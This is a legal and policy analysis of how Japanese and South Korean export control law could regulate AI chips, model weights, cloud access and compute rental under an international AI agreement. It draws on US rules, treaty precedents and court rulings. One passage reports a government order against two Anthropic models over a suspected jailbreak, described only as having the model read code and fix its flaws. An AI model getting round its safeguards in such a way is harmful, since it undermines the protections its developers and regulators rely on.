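For a government worried about the release of model weights itself, the exemption removes the only chance to apply a control that could work. There is a good argument for the exemption after publication, when a licence requirement would burden honest researchers without stopping anyone else. METI could narrow the exemption without the Diet because it is in a ministerial ordinance. An AI agreement that covered open-weight models would need Japan to narrow the exemption and South Korea to settle what "already" means.

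If a company trains a public model further on confidential chip data and keeps the new weights secret, those weights can still be subject to control. Whether they need a licence would depend on the control list entry. A threshold based on training operations might miss them, because the additional training is usually a tiny share of the total.

### Using a model without receiving it

Most customers use a model by sending text to the developer's servers and getting an answer back, without ever downloading the model. METI has explained its view of cloud services several times since 2012, and the table shows how that view applies to a secret model that METI had listed as a program.

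| What the Japanese developer does | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Sends the weights to a customer in Singapore | Yes |
| Stores the weights on a rented server in Singapore for its own use | In principle, no |
| Lets the customer in Singapore use the model online | Yes, unless the model is a commercial program |

Storage does not require a licence because METI considers a storage contract to be for keeping information rather than handing it over. This changes if the storage company is reading or using the technology and the customer knows, or finds out later and does nothing. METI repeated this explanation in its 2023 training slides.

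The control covers online use because METI added a definition to its circular in 2013 under which "providing" technology means putting it in a state in which others can use it. The draft had referred to something that benefits the other person, and dropping those words made the final definition wider. METI applies the definition to software that customers use over the internet. The company is making the program usable, so it needs a licence if the program is controlled.

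METI also answers questions about particular services. One example is CADDi Drawer, a cloud service that analyses customers' engineering drawings. A customer may need a licence if its drawings contain controlled technology and its staff abroad can open them. In September 2022 a company asked METI to confirm its reading of the law for customers who block that access, and METI replied within 18 days. An AI developer could use the same procedure before opening a service to foreigners.

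The exception for commercial programs would matter a lot. It roughly covers software that anyone can buy or download without restriction and use without the supplier's help. A chatbot open to anyone with an email address might qualify, but a model offered only to selected customers probably wouldn't. Like the exception for publication, this one weakens the control as more people gain access.

If METI listed weights as technical information instead of as a program, the developer could argue that its customers receive only the model's answers, not its weights. An agreement meant to cover online use would therefore do better to call the model a program.

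South Korean officials seem to treat online use much as METI does, since 김 reported that they had already classified some cloud services and online software as strategic items. The Foreign Trade Act may therefore still apply to a developer in Seoul that keeps the weights on its own servers.

### Renting out bare computing power

Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 1,000 H100s in an Osaka data centre, uploads its own code and data, trains a model and downloads the result. The data centre would not need a licence. The chips never leave Japan, and METI's test for online software is whether the provider is making a controlled program available, but here the customer supplied the program. If the data centre had installed listed chip-design software on the machines, it would need a licence for the software but still not for the computing.

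If METI had listed model weights, the final download might need a licence. But the customer in Shanghai would have to apply for it, and METI has little power over that customer.

Japan has another route in Article 25(6) of the Foreign Exchange Act, which covers services to non-residents, because the Act defines services broadly enough that renting out a computer would count. The government would need to rely on one of the article's grounds (a treaty, peace or a cabinet decision) and then issue a Cabinet Order. The Shanghai company couldn't easily avoid this control by renting through a Japanese subsidiary. The subsidiary could rent the chips freely because it would count as a resident, but passing the access on to its parent would be a service to a non-resident.

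The weak point is the low basic fine for unlicensed services. But the maximum fine rises with the value of the transaction, so it would be higher for something as expensive as renting 1,000 advanced chips for a year.

In South Korea, MOTIR could try using the special trade measures in Article 5 of the Foreign Trade Act. It would first have to show that the Act counts computing rental as a traded service, and none of the services named in the older text of the decree obviously covers it.

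### The American rule on remote access

The United States dealt with the problem in November 2026 by controlling chip exports rather than rental contracts. Exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the rule. Officials review applications case by case, and systems that only recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

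The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide. For H100s, that gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

This threshold is fairly low. At a realistic 40 per cent of their top speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the rule would have covered the cluster behind DeepSeek's V3, whose 2,048 H800s have a combined TPP of about 32 million.

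The owner or operator of a data centre that starts renting to such a company after the sale must also get a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres already renting to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements open to dispute.

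The rule applies wherever the data centre is. The Osaka company in the example would be supplying a TPP of 15.8 million, so it would need an American licence even though it needs no Japanese one. For American chips, the United States has therefore filled most of the gap in Japanese and Korean law. BIS has also warned that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American system, so Tokyo and Seoul have good reason to watch their own data centres even if they pass no rule.

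METI and MOTIR could copy only part of this. When listed chips go to a data centre abroad, either ministry can ask who will rent them, refuse the licence or attach conditions. Neither has a clear power to act if the data centre's customers change years later, and chips that stay in Japan or South Korea need no export licence.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Chips for American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI hub hopes rise*, expects the rule to make South Korea more attractive for data centres, though electricity shortages could hold the country back and some Korean companies have invested in the countries affected. A larger computing rental business in South Korea would also mean more foreign customers to check.

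The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its remote access rule on November 15, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and put it into force four days later, on November 19. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect, whereas Japan's METI and South Korea's MOTIR normally take comments beforehand.

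### The American controls on models

The November rule also ended the first American control on model weights. That control took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies didn't have to comply until May 15, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. The Commerce Department never enforced the control, but the entry for weights stayed in the regulations for 22 months.

In the meantime the department had restricted two models without using a public rule. On June 12, 2026, the American developer Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had no quick way to separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it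 switched both models off for everyone.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and Fortune (2026) reported that the department had used national security export controls. Anthropic cited "national security authorities" without naming a regulation. The letter was probably an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell one company that it needs a licence for something not on the public list. The department used such letters in 2022 to stop Nvidia selling its best AI chips to China, weeks before it published a rule.

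Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but had received only verbal evidence of one. By Anthropic's account, the method consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. Anthropic was losing business every day when it gave this account, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern. However, its complaint about the process is valid whichever side was right about the jailbreak.

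The restriction lasted 18 days. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported a partial release on June 26. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

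The 2025 rule had a threshold, a definition and a four-month wait before companies had to comply, and opponents had time to defeat it. The 2026 letter took effect within hours and covered use of the models as well as transfers of the weights. It also shut out American customers whom the government did not want to restrict. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A company that could do so could obey a similar order without switching off its models for everyone.

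### Could Tokyo or Seoul send such a letter?

METI's inform notice is the nearest Japanese equivalent, and it covers unlisted technology as well as goods. But METI has to connect the transfer with weapons. It could do so for a model that might help a foreign army design missiles, but this would be harder for a model that is good at finding flaws in ordinary software, unless METI could point to a military buyer.

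The notice would also cover fewer people than the American letter did. Most foreign staff in Japan are residents, so they could keep working with the model unless the 2022 rules on foreign influence applied to them.

MOTIR can send a similar notice, and because Korean controls focus on nationality, they would also cover foreign staff. But South Korea's ordinary catch-all control mainly concerns weapons of mass destruction, so MOTIR would probably have to name particular buyers of a general AI model as restricted end users.

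South Koreans mostly experienced the June order as its targets. On August 31 Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, warned that such controls could return at any time. He argued that South Korea has to be able to make its own frontier models (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The government already funds a national project to build them, though Ha wants to review whether the project can still narrow the gap.

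Officials who fear losing access to American models are unlikely to press for Korean controls on models without first getting assurances from Washington. If the Korean project succeeds, however, Seoul will own weights that other governments want it to protect, and whether to add them to the control list will become a practical question.

### Reporting deals before the contract

Japan also has a lighter tool. Since December 2024, companies have had to tell METI about sensitive technology transfers before signing the contract. This requirement rests on Article 10(3) of a ministerial ordinance and on a notice that lists the technologies and what to report, so METI can add a technology by changing the notice. The list covers technologies that need no licence under the control list but that Japan does not want to lose, such as how to make carbon fibre or permanent magnets.

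The company reports the planned deal, and officials discuss with the company how to keep the technology from leaking. If they still fear that the technology will end up in weapons, METI can send an inform notice, and the company then needs a licence. Otherwise the deal can go ahead.

The list has grown quickly:

| Date | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | The scheme starts | 10 |
| January 2025 | METI proposes five more: magnetic sensors, titanium sponge and three battery technologies | 15 |
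| January 14, 2026 | Further additions take effect | 24 |
| January 30, 2027 | Six more expected, including technology for electric car batteries and chipmaking equipment | 30 |

The total of 24 and the six expected additions come from RYT9, a Thai news site that summarised a Kyodo news agency story on December 8, 2026. If METI made no other changes in between, the January 2026 round added nine technologies. It took effect 61 days after METI published the final notice.

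Transfers to 27 countries, including the United States and South Korea, need no report because Japan trusts their export controls. These seem to be the Group A countries in the catch-all rules.

The scheme would suit some transfers of AI models well. If a Tokyo developer wanted to let a data centre in the United Arab Emirates run its best model, it would have to tell METI who would hold the weights and for what purpose before it made any commitment. Officials could ask for encryption or for limits on who may copy the files. They would also learn how often such deals happen, which would help them write a sensible licence requirement later. Because the burden is small, companies might accept the scheme years before they would accept a licence requirement.

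It would need changes, though. The existing entries cover know-how for designing or making goods, so METI would again have to decide which goods a language model belongs to. The exemption for trusted countries would leave out any transfer to the United States, where a Japanese developer might well rent its servers. And a developer that posts its weights online signs no contract, so it would have nothing to report to METI. An AI agreement could fix this last problem by requiring developers to report planned releases as well as planned sales.

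The ¥500,000 fine for failing to report is too small to matter to a large AI company. Such a company would probably report anyway, because it needs METI's goodwill for its other licences, but a small company with one valuable model and an impatient foreign buyer might not report.

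## Which AI commitments would still need a new law?

Both countries would need new legislation to register, limit or inspect large training runs at home (the sixth test obligation), or to require tests before a model's domestic release. The export control Acts let METI and MOTIR regulate trade, but don't give them general power over what a company does with its own computers inside the country. Each parliament could amend its existing law on domestic AI, which is the AI Promotion Act of 2025 in Japan and the AI Basic Act in South Korea.

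Suppose a company in Osaka owns a data centre, trains a model there and sells it only to customers in Japan. Nothing leaves the country. Article 1 of the Foreign Exchange Act provides for controls on "international transactions", in the words of Japanese Law Translation, and the Foreign Trade Act's purpose is to promote foreign trade. The ministries do have some power over things close to the training run, such as imported chips and foreign customers:

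| Domestic duty | Does anything cross a border? | Closest power in Japan | Closest power in South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register a large training run | Usually only the chips, earlier | Reports from importers and exporters | Requests for data under a trade treaty |
| Limit its size | Usually only the chips, earlier | Import approval for chips | Import restrictions on chips |
| Test a model before domestic release | Only if people abroad can get or use it | Conditions on an export licence | Conditions on an export licence |
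| Inspect a data centre | No | Entry to the premises of traders and "relevant" persons | Entry to the premises of certain exporters |

### Registering and limiting training runs

METI's power to demand reports covers imports as well as exports, so METI could arguably ask a company how many AI chips it has bought from abroad and where it installed them.

South Korea's power is broader in one respect, because it also covers organisations that do not export. Article 9 of the country's 2016 text lets the minister request data from companies and other organisations to honour a treaty "concerning trade". But an agreement on training runs might not count as a trade treaty. The article also forbids officials to pass on business secrets without the company's consent, which would be a problem if the agreement required governments to share their registers.

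Either power would produce a list of who owns chips, which is different from a list of training runs. The European Union's notification threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations shows why. For H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed:

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds ≈ 293,000 chip-days

About 3,250 chips would therefore reach the threshold in 90 days. METI could learn from import records that a company has 3,250 chips, but not whether the company used them during those 90 days to train one model or to answer customers' questions. A Japanese developer that rented chips in another country would import none, so it might not appear in the records.

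Limiting the size of a training run is harder still. To carry out a binding treaty, METI could restrict imports of AI chips under Article 52 of its Act, and MOTIR could do the same under Article 11 of its own. This would slow the growth of computing power, but it would also affect hospitals, car makers and other users of the same chips. It wouldn't cap the size of a training run, because the same chips can do more operations by running for longer. The 3,250 chips in the example would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 900 days. Import rules also don't cover chips made domestically, such as the AI chips that Samsung manufactures for Rebellions, a South Korean start-up that designs them.

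METI could try to get around this by approving a chip import on condition that the buyer never trains a model above the limit. That would stretch the Act a long way, because conditions must be the minimum necessary to carry out the approval, and this one would regulate domestic computing for years after the chips cleared customs. It would also apply only to new chips, and breaking it would probably carry the same ¥100,000 civil fine as breaking a condition on a treaty-based export approval.

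Article 46 also lets MOTIR order traders to adjust the quantity, quality or price of goods to meet treaty obligations, but it applies only to exported goods.

### Testing models before release

If METI listed model weights, it could refuse to license their export until an approved laboratory had tested the model. A company in Osaka could still release the model in Japan immediately, without the test, if it blocked foreign users. The rule would then protect customers in Singapore from an untested model, but not customers in Osaka.

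South Korea's nationality rule could also cover foreign residents, but a developer in Seoul could still release the model to South Koreans without a licence. A government that wants to protect its own public from a dangerous model needs a law that applies to the release, whoever the users are.

### Inspecting an exporter and inspecting a data centre

The inspection powers look more promising at first. Article 68 lets METI enter not just the offices and factories of a trader or relevant person, but any "other" facility of theirs. If the owner of the Osaka data centre imported its chips, METI could probably send in an inspector.

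Officials may inspect only as far as needed to enforce the Act. They could compare import papers with the chips in the racks, or check whether a foreign customer had used listed software. To measure the size of a training run, they would need the logs showing which chips ran which job, or the developer's own notes. If the run was purely domestic, those records have no bearing on anything the Act controls.

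South Korea's power is narrower. Article 48 of the 2016 text covers people who hold an export licence for controlled goods and people who exported, or tried to export, such goods without one. MOTIR can ask them about the importing country, the buyer, the end use, the transport and the payment. Officials can also inspect books, documents and other things at the exporter's office, place of business, factory or warehouse. This works well for finding out where a shipment of chips went, but the article does not cover a data centre operator that has never exported a controlled item.

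Neither Act provides for inspectors from another country or an international body. That would be a serious gap, since governments that distrust each other are unlikely to accept a national ministry's word about companies in its own country.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention required

The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. It deals with a dual-use industry, and most of its duties apply inside each country. According to the United Nations' summary, governments must declare relevant chemical production, open the plants involved to inspectors, and monitor transfers of certain toxic chemicals.

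Japan met part of the Convention through the Foreign Exchange Act and the rest through a new statute, Japan's *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995), here called the Chemical Weapons Act:

| Duty | Where Japan put it |
|---|---|
| License exports of listed chemicals | Foreign Exchange Act, Article 48 |
| Approve imports of the most dangerous chemicals | Foreign Exchange Act, Article 52, to which the new statute refers |
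| Ban making and possessing chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Act, Article 3 |
| License and limit production and use | Chemical Weapons Act, Articles 4 to 12 |
| Declare production, use, exports and imports | Chemical Weapons Act, Articles 21 and 24 to 29 |
| Admit international inspectors | Chemical Weapons Act, Articles 30 and 31 |

The production rules resemble a cap on computing. METI must refuse a manufacturing licence if the plant would exceed its own capacity limit or push Japan's total capacity above the limit in the Convention. A similar rule for AI could require a licence for each large data centre and make the ministry refuse new licences once the country had reached its share.

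The chemical declarations would be a suitable model for a register of training runs. Companies that make certain less dangerous chemicals must tell METI how much they expect to make next year, if the amount is above a threshold, and afterwards how much they made. An AI developer could likewise declare a planned run and later report its actual size. Japan put even the yearly reporting of exports and imports of these chemicals into the new statute, although METI already had a general power to ask traders for reports.

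For inspections of chemical plants, the Diet spelled out powers that the Foreign Exchange Act doesn't mention. International inspectors may enter a site with a METI official present, take photographs and samples, and question people. They may install seals and monitoring devices in a licensed plant, and nobody may remove these without good reason. METI can also require companies to provide information that Japan needs to answer questions from the international body or another member government. Since the Diet thought it necessary to put these powers in law for chemical plants, METI would have a weak case if it claimed that a general power to inspect "objects" let it install a monitoring device in a data centre.

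The penalties would need rethinking for AI, because the fines would be negligible for a large AI company. The maximum fine for refusing an international inspection is ¥300,000. Making one of the most dangerous chemicals without a licence carries up to three years in prison, a fine of up to ¥1 million, or both.

The Diet passed the Act on April 5, 1995, about 27 months after the Convention opened for signature but only 16 days after members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The detailed rules, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry's *Regulations for Enforcement of the Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (1995), date from May 1. According to METI's *Chemical Weapons*, a web page for officials in other countries, Japan put some of the controls into force on May 5, without waiting for the Convention to take effect, because it wanted to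 prevent another attack. Japan ratified the Convention that September, and the Convention took effect in April 1997.

The Diet can evidently legislate as quickly as METI can write an ordinance, but in this case it did so only after a mass poisoning. Officials must also have done much of the drafting beforehand, since two weeks is too short to write 48 articles on chemical production. An AI bill drafted before an accident could pass about as quickly after one.

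South Korea also needed a separate statute. Its National Assembly passed a law on the manufacture, import and export of specific chemicals in August 1996, about three and a half years after the Convention opened for signature, and the government ratified the Convention in April 1997. So neither country treated its export control law as enough to carry out the Convention.

### Agreements that trade law could carry

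The Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for rough diamonds, is a counterexample. Governments adopted it at Interlaken, Switzerland, on November 5, 2002, to stop rebel groups from using diamonds to fund wars. Each shipment must travel in a sealed container with a certificate, and participants may not export to countries outside the scheme.

Japan passed no new statute for its rough diamond rules, though the Cabinet presumably had to amend the Export Trade Control Order, since rough diamonds have their own row in one of its tables. METI issued the export and import rules on December 27, 2002, and they applied from January 10, 2003, 66 days after the Interlaken meeting. The import rules replaced earlier rules on diamonds from Sierra Leone and Liberia, and exempted shipments that had left port before January 10 (METI).

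South Korea joined the Kimberley Process in 2003 and now applies it through MOTIR's public notice on special trade measures. Imports in 2020 were only about $1.5 million, with 114 certificates, according to the Kimberley Process' *South Korea*.

The same figures show why this precedent makes trade law look more capable than it is. South Korea produces no rough diamonds, and Japan has no diamond mines. The scheme also calls for producing countries to control diamonds between the mine and the border, but neither country had any to control. Large training runs are different, because both countries have their own developers and data centres.

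The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers exports, imports, transit and brokering of conventional weapons, but does not limit how many weapons a country makes. Japan ratified it in May 2014, eleven months after signing, and does not appear to have needed a new statute, since METI already licensed arms exports under the Foreign Exchange Act. South Korea ratified it in November 2016, more than three years after signing. It had told the United Nations in January 2014, in the *National Report of the Republic of Korea* on small arms, that it already had rules to control transfers of these weapons. A lack of export control powers therefore probably had little to do with the delay.

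Trade in endangered species is the most instructive case. Japan joined the convention on this trade, known as CITES, in 1980 and carried it out through import and export rules under the Foreign Exchange Act. Once a smuggled animal was inside Japan, a dealer could generally sell it openly. The Diet did not pass a statute on domestic sales until 1987, after criticism from abroad. It replaced that statute with a broader one in 1992.

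South Korea joined CITES in 1993 and now issues CITES permits under a 2004 wildlife statute, which the environment ministry administers. It regulates a lot of trade through statutes like this one. According to the WTO's *Korea, Republic of Member profile*, the Foreign Trade Act and 64 other laws govern import approval, up from 56 laws in 2016. MOTIR collects other ministries' trade rules in a single public notice. The Foreign Trade Act can also support a restriction without another statute. The WTO's *Korea, Republic of #3662 (v.5)* (2026) lists an export restriction meant to conserve natural resources whose only legal bases are Article 11 of the Act and a ministerial notice.

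| Agreement | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | New statute, 1995 | New statute, 1996 |
| Kimberley Process | Trade rules, in force 66 days after adoption | Public notice under the Foreign Trade Act |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Existing export law, as far as is known | Transfer controls already in place |
| Endangered species | Trade rules from 1980, statute on domestic sales in 1987 | Now under a wildlife statute of 2004 |

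An agreement covering only AI chips would resemble the Arms Trade Treaty. If it also capped training runs, it would be closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Japan and South Korea would probably need new laws to carry out the cap.

### Is a non-binding promise enough?

Most recent AI commitments between governments are non-binding political promises. The treaty clauses in both Acts seem to require a binding agreement, but Japan and South Korea have often used other legal grounds to carry out non-binding ones.

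The Kimberley Process is a scheme "based on national laws and practices" that meets agreed minimum standards, according to its founding text, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002). Japan has even acted on a decision by one of the scheme's working groups. In April 2024 METI stated in a circular that it would not approve imports of rough diamonds from the Central African Republic. The change took effect 30 days later.

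Japan's ban on Russian diamonds is clearer, because METI gave its legal reason. METI said the ban contributed to international efforts for peace, which is a separate ground from treaty obligations. The ban applied even to rough diamonds with a valid Kimberley certificate. G7 leaders said on December 6, 2023, that they would restrict imports of Russian diamonds from January 1, 2024. The Japanese cabinet agreed to a ban on December 15, and METI amended its import notice on December 20. The ban on diamonds shipped from Russia began on January 1, 26 days after the G7 statement, though importers with existing contracts got three more months.

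The export control groups are not treaties either, and METI uses the peace and security ground to put their decisions into law. This can be slow. The controls that took effect on December 6, 2022 mostly carried out what the groups had agreed in 2021, at least eleven months earlier (METI). The speed seems to depend much more on political urgency than on whether a commitment is binding.

South Korea's position is less clear, since the Kimberley Process is not obviously a trade treaty or generally accepted international law. But Article 5 has another ground, for cases where "international cooperation for maintaining world peace and security" changes trading conditions so drastically that the change harms, or is likely to harm, South Korean trade. MOTIR could try to use this ground for an informal AI agreement, though it would have to show the harm to trade.

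A statement by a group of leaders could therefore be enough for Japan to restrict AI chip imports or exports, if the government could connect it to peace. Neither such a statement nor a binding treaty would help with the domestic duties, because the treaty clauses give the ministries more reasons to restrict trade but no power over anything else.

### Export law as a bridge

A government could still start with export controls and legislate for the rest later. Recent changes to the control lists took effect within six months of the draft, whereas both countries took years to pass laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a dangerous model could appear within a year, controlling chips and weights in the meantime is very useful. Officials would also learn who buys large numbers of chips, which would help them write a sensible domestic law.

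The United States first carried out the Kimberley Process through voluntary interim measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Diamonds and Conflict*. Congress replaced these with legal duties in the *Clean Diamond Trade Act* in April 2003, 171 days after the Interlaken meeting. Participants could not trade rough diamonds with non-participants, so American dealers had a strong commercial reason to want the law.

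The objection to starting with export controls is that they may satisfy everyone who was pressing for the rest of the agreement. Japan's experience with endangered species supports this, since seven years passed between the trade rules and the first statute on domestic sales. The danger is probably greater for AI, because under the MATCH bill the United States would ask only for export controls. Once METI and MOTIR had adopted them, it would have little reason to insist that Japan and South Korea also inspect their own data centres, and those countries' AI companies would be glad to avoid the inspections.

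It is hard to know whether Japan would have regulated domestic wildlife sales sooner without the trade rules. It might have joined the wildlife trade convention later instead. But the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests a way to keep pressure on Japan to pass domestic legislation. Japan usually passes the necessary domestic law before it ratifies a treaty, and in 1995 the Diet passed the chemical weapons statute five months before ratification. If an AI treaty covered training runs as well as exports, the government would have to get a bill through the Diet before Japan could become a full member.

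A non-binding agreement has no such step, so it would need a substitute. The governments could set a deadline for the domestic laws and agree to publish the names of members that missed it. They could also let the export measures expire on that date, but this would put little pressure on a government whose chip industry would welcome the expiry. Or they could withhold a benefit, such as easier licences for AI chips, from members without a domestic law, which would give Japanese and South Korean companies a reason to want such a law.

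## Who could stop a control made this way?

A court in Tokyo or Seoul could strike down an export control that goes further than parliament allowed, but an exporter would first have to sue, and the case would probably take years. Another government could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which works even more slowly. The best evidence on the courts comes from Japan, where companies have twice persuaded judges, in 1969 and 2025, that officials had read the export control rules too broadly.

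### The COCOM judgment of 1969

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated an embargo on strategic exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee (COCOM). Japan joined in 1952. The members' agreements on what to block were oral and secret, and none was a treaty.

In November 1968 the organisers of a Japanese industrial exhibition in Beijing and Shanghai applied to export about 1,000 kinds of exhibit. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI, METI's predecessor) refused 19 of them, mostly electronics, because they were on the COCOM list. The Beijing show went ahead without them, but the organisers said their angry Chinese hosts then cancelled the Shanghai show. The organisers sued the state for ¥1 million for damage to their reputation.

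The Tokyo District Court found the refusal unlawful in July 1969. In the judgment, which the Courts of Japan publish in full, the judges held that the freedom to do business under Article 22 of the constitution included exporting, so any limit had to be as small as possible. The Foreign Exchange Act of that time allowed limits only to protect the balance of payments and the healthy development of trade and the economy. The minister could therefore refuse an export only for reasons that were "purely and directly" economic, in the Nomos Corporation's translation. COCOM's aim of slowing the growth of communist military power was political.

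The government argued that the refusal was economic after all, because if Japan broke the COCOM agreements, the United States and others might retaliate by cutting off technology, loans and markets, which would hurt the Japanese economy. The court replied that an indirect economic effect was not enough. It would not judge whether Japan should follow COCOM, but it held that the government needed a domestic law to do so. The organisers had pointed out that the finance minister had told a Diet committee much the same thing in March 1968.

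The organisers still lost and had to pay the costs of the case. The state owed damages only if the minister had acted deliberately or negligently, and the court found neither. There was no settled case law on the question, many people in government shared the minister's reading, and MITI had long acted on it.

MITI kept enforcing the COCOM list under the same Act. Nomos, a Washington firm that studied the system about two decades later, calls the ruling "almost irrelevant" in the long run, because exporters rarely questioned the ministry's decisions. The question came up again in a criminal case, but the Supreme Court of Japan (1975) avoided it by finding that the missing export approval had nothing to do with the COCOM list.

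### How the Toshiba Machine affair changed the Act

The Diet did not fully close the gap until 1987, when it acted because of American anger over a sale by Toshiba Machine. Between December 1982 and June 1983, the company had shipped four large milling machines to the Soviet Union for making ship propellers. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, which the rules didn't allow for Soviet buyers, so the company declared them as two-axis machines. American officials believed the propellers made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find.

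Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, visited in December 1986 and asked the Japanese government to investigate, according to Yamamoto's slides for CISTEC. The affair became public the following spring.

By then the three-year time limit for prosecuting anyone over the machines themselves had passed. Prosecutors instead charged Toshiba Machine over twelve cutter heads it had shipped in June 1984 and some software that a trading company's employee had carried to the Soviet Union in a handbag. The case, *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), ended in convictions in the Tokyo District Court in March 1988. The judges did not adopt the American view of the harm. They noted in the company's favour, among other points, that nobody had proved that the machines hindered international peace and security.

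The amended Act let the government require a licence for goods on the ground of international peace and security, the ground METI relies on today. *Developments in 1988*, a survey of case law in the *Waseda Bulletin of Comparative Law*, notes that a 1980 amendment had already added "security clauses" for technology and some financial transactions, so the 1987 amendment completed a change that had started earlier. The 1987 amendment also raised the longest prison term from three years to five and the longest export ban from one year to three. MITI's licensing staff grew from 40 to 103 within a year.

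The history suggests that a court judgment matters less than an ally's displeasure. The government did not amend the Act until 11 years after the 1969 ruling, but it changed the law within months of the Toshiba Machine affair becoming public. Critics called that change "An Amendment to Persuade the U.S.A."

The 1987 amendment made security a lawful reason for refusing an export but didn't overturn the rest of the court's reasoning. The government still has to base any refusal on a reason in the Act, and a chain of indirect effects may still not be enough to justify it.

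### What Japanese courts require of a ministerial rule

The current test for ministerial ordinances comes from a case about non-prescription drugs. In 2009 the health ministry issued an ordinance banning internet and mail-order sales of two of the three legal classes of these drugs, which made up about 67 per cent of sales. Two online retailers asked the courts to confirm that they could keep selling these drugs.

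In January 2013 the Supreme Court ruled for the retailers and declared the ban void. An ordinance must fit the purpose of the Act behind it. If the ordinance seriously restricts people's freedom to do their work, the Act must clearly show that the Diet meant to delegate the power to impose a restriction of that kind and extent. Judges may also consider the debates that led to the Act. The drug statute required shops to have qualified staff sell the drugs and give information, but did not require them to do so face to face. Although officials had told the Diet that they favoured sales in person, the court doubted that the Diet had intended a ban.

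The lawyer 石下 (2013) reads the decision narrowly, as rejecting only a blanket ban made by ordinance. In his view, the court did not decide whether a partial restriction would be lawful or whether the Diet could impose a ban by statute. This seems right about the result, but the court's test is general and requires the Act to be clearer when the rule is stricter.

A court would probably uphold METI's ordinance on AI chips. The Act plainly lets the government require licences for goods, the Cabinet Order has a heading for integrated circuits, and exporters can still sell chips if METI approves. An ordinance on model weights would be more vulnerable to challenge, because a language model doesn't fit the Act's description of technology well. An ordinance that shut foreigners out of a Japanese model altogether would be the most vulnerable, because it would be close to the blanket ban that the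 court rejected.

A more recent case came from export control itself. Ohkawara Kakohki, a company in Yokohama, makes spray dryers, which turn liquids into powder. Some of these machines need an export licence because they could help to make biological weapons. In 2020 the police arrested three people from the company for exporting dryers without one. Two of them spent almost a year in detention. The third fell ill in detention and died. Prosecutors later dropped the case, shortly before the trial was due to begin. The company sued, and in December 2023 a court awarded it ¥160 million (The Japan Times, 2023).

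The dispute was over the word "disinfect" in METI's ordinance. A dryer needed a licence if, among other things, someone could sterilise or disinfect the inside without taking it apart. The police argued that heating the empty machine counted, and that killing one kind of dangerous microbe was enough. The Tokyo High Court disagreed in May 2025, in a judgment that CISTEC quotes at length. METI had added the entry only to carry out an agreement in the Australia Group, and in that agreement disinfection meant using chemicals. The court also found that METI officials had warned the police about problems with their reading. Neither the state nor the Tokyo government appealed.

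Several points in the judgment matter for an AI control:

- Judges decide what an ordinance means. They take METI's view into account, but it isn't final.
- Circulars bind officials, not the public, so METI can't use one to widen a control.
- When a rule that carries criminal penalties is unclear, courts should read it narrowly.
- If an ordinance carries out an international agreement, the agreement can limit what the ordinance covers.

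The last point means that the drafters of an AI agreement would also be shaping Japanese criminal law. If the agreement covered only models trained with more than a certain number of operations, METI could not easily apply the same wording to models trained with fewer. A chip threshold set in TPP is much more likely to survive a court challenge than an entry for models with "dangerous capabilities", because an exporter can calculate TPP but may have no agreed way to test for those capabilities.

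The High Court also remarked that a ministry cannot use an ordinance, in place of a statute, to add new items to a control that restricts people's rights. The court probably meant that an ordinance can only fill in what the Act and the Cabinet Order have left to it. Taken literally, though, the remark would threaten much of what METI does, including the controls on chipmaking tools it added in 2023 without waiting for a multilateral list. A company challenging an AI ordinance would certainly quote it.

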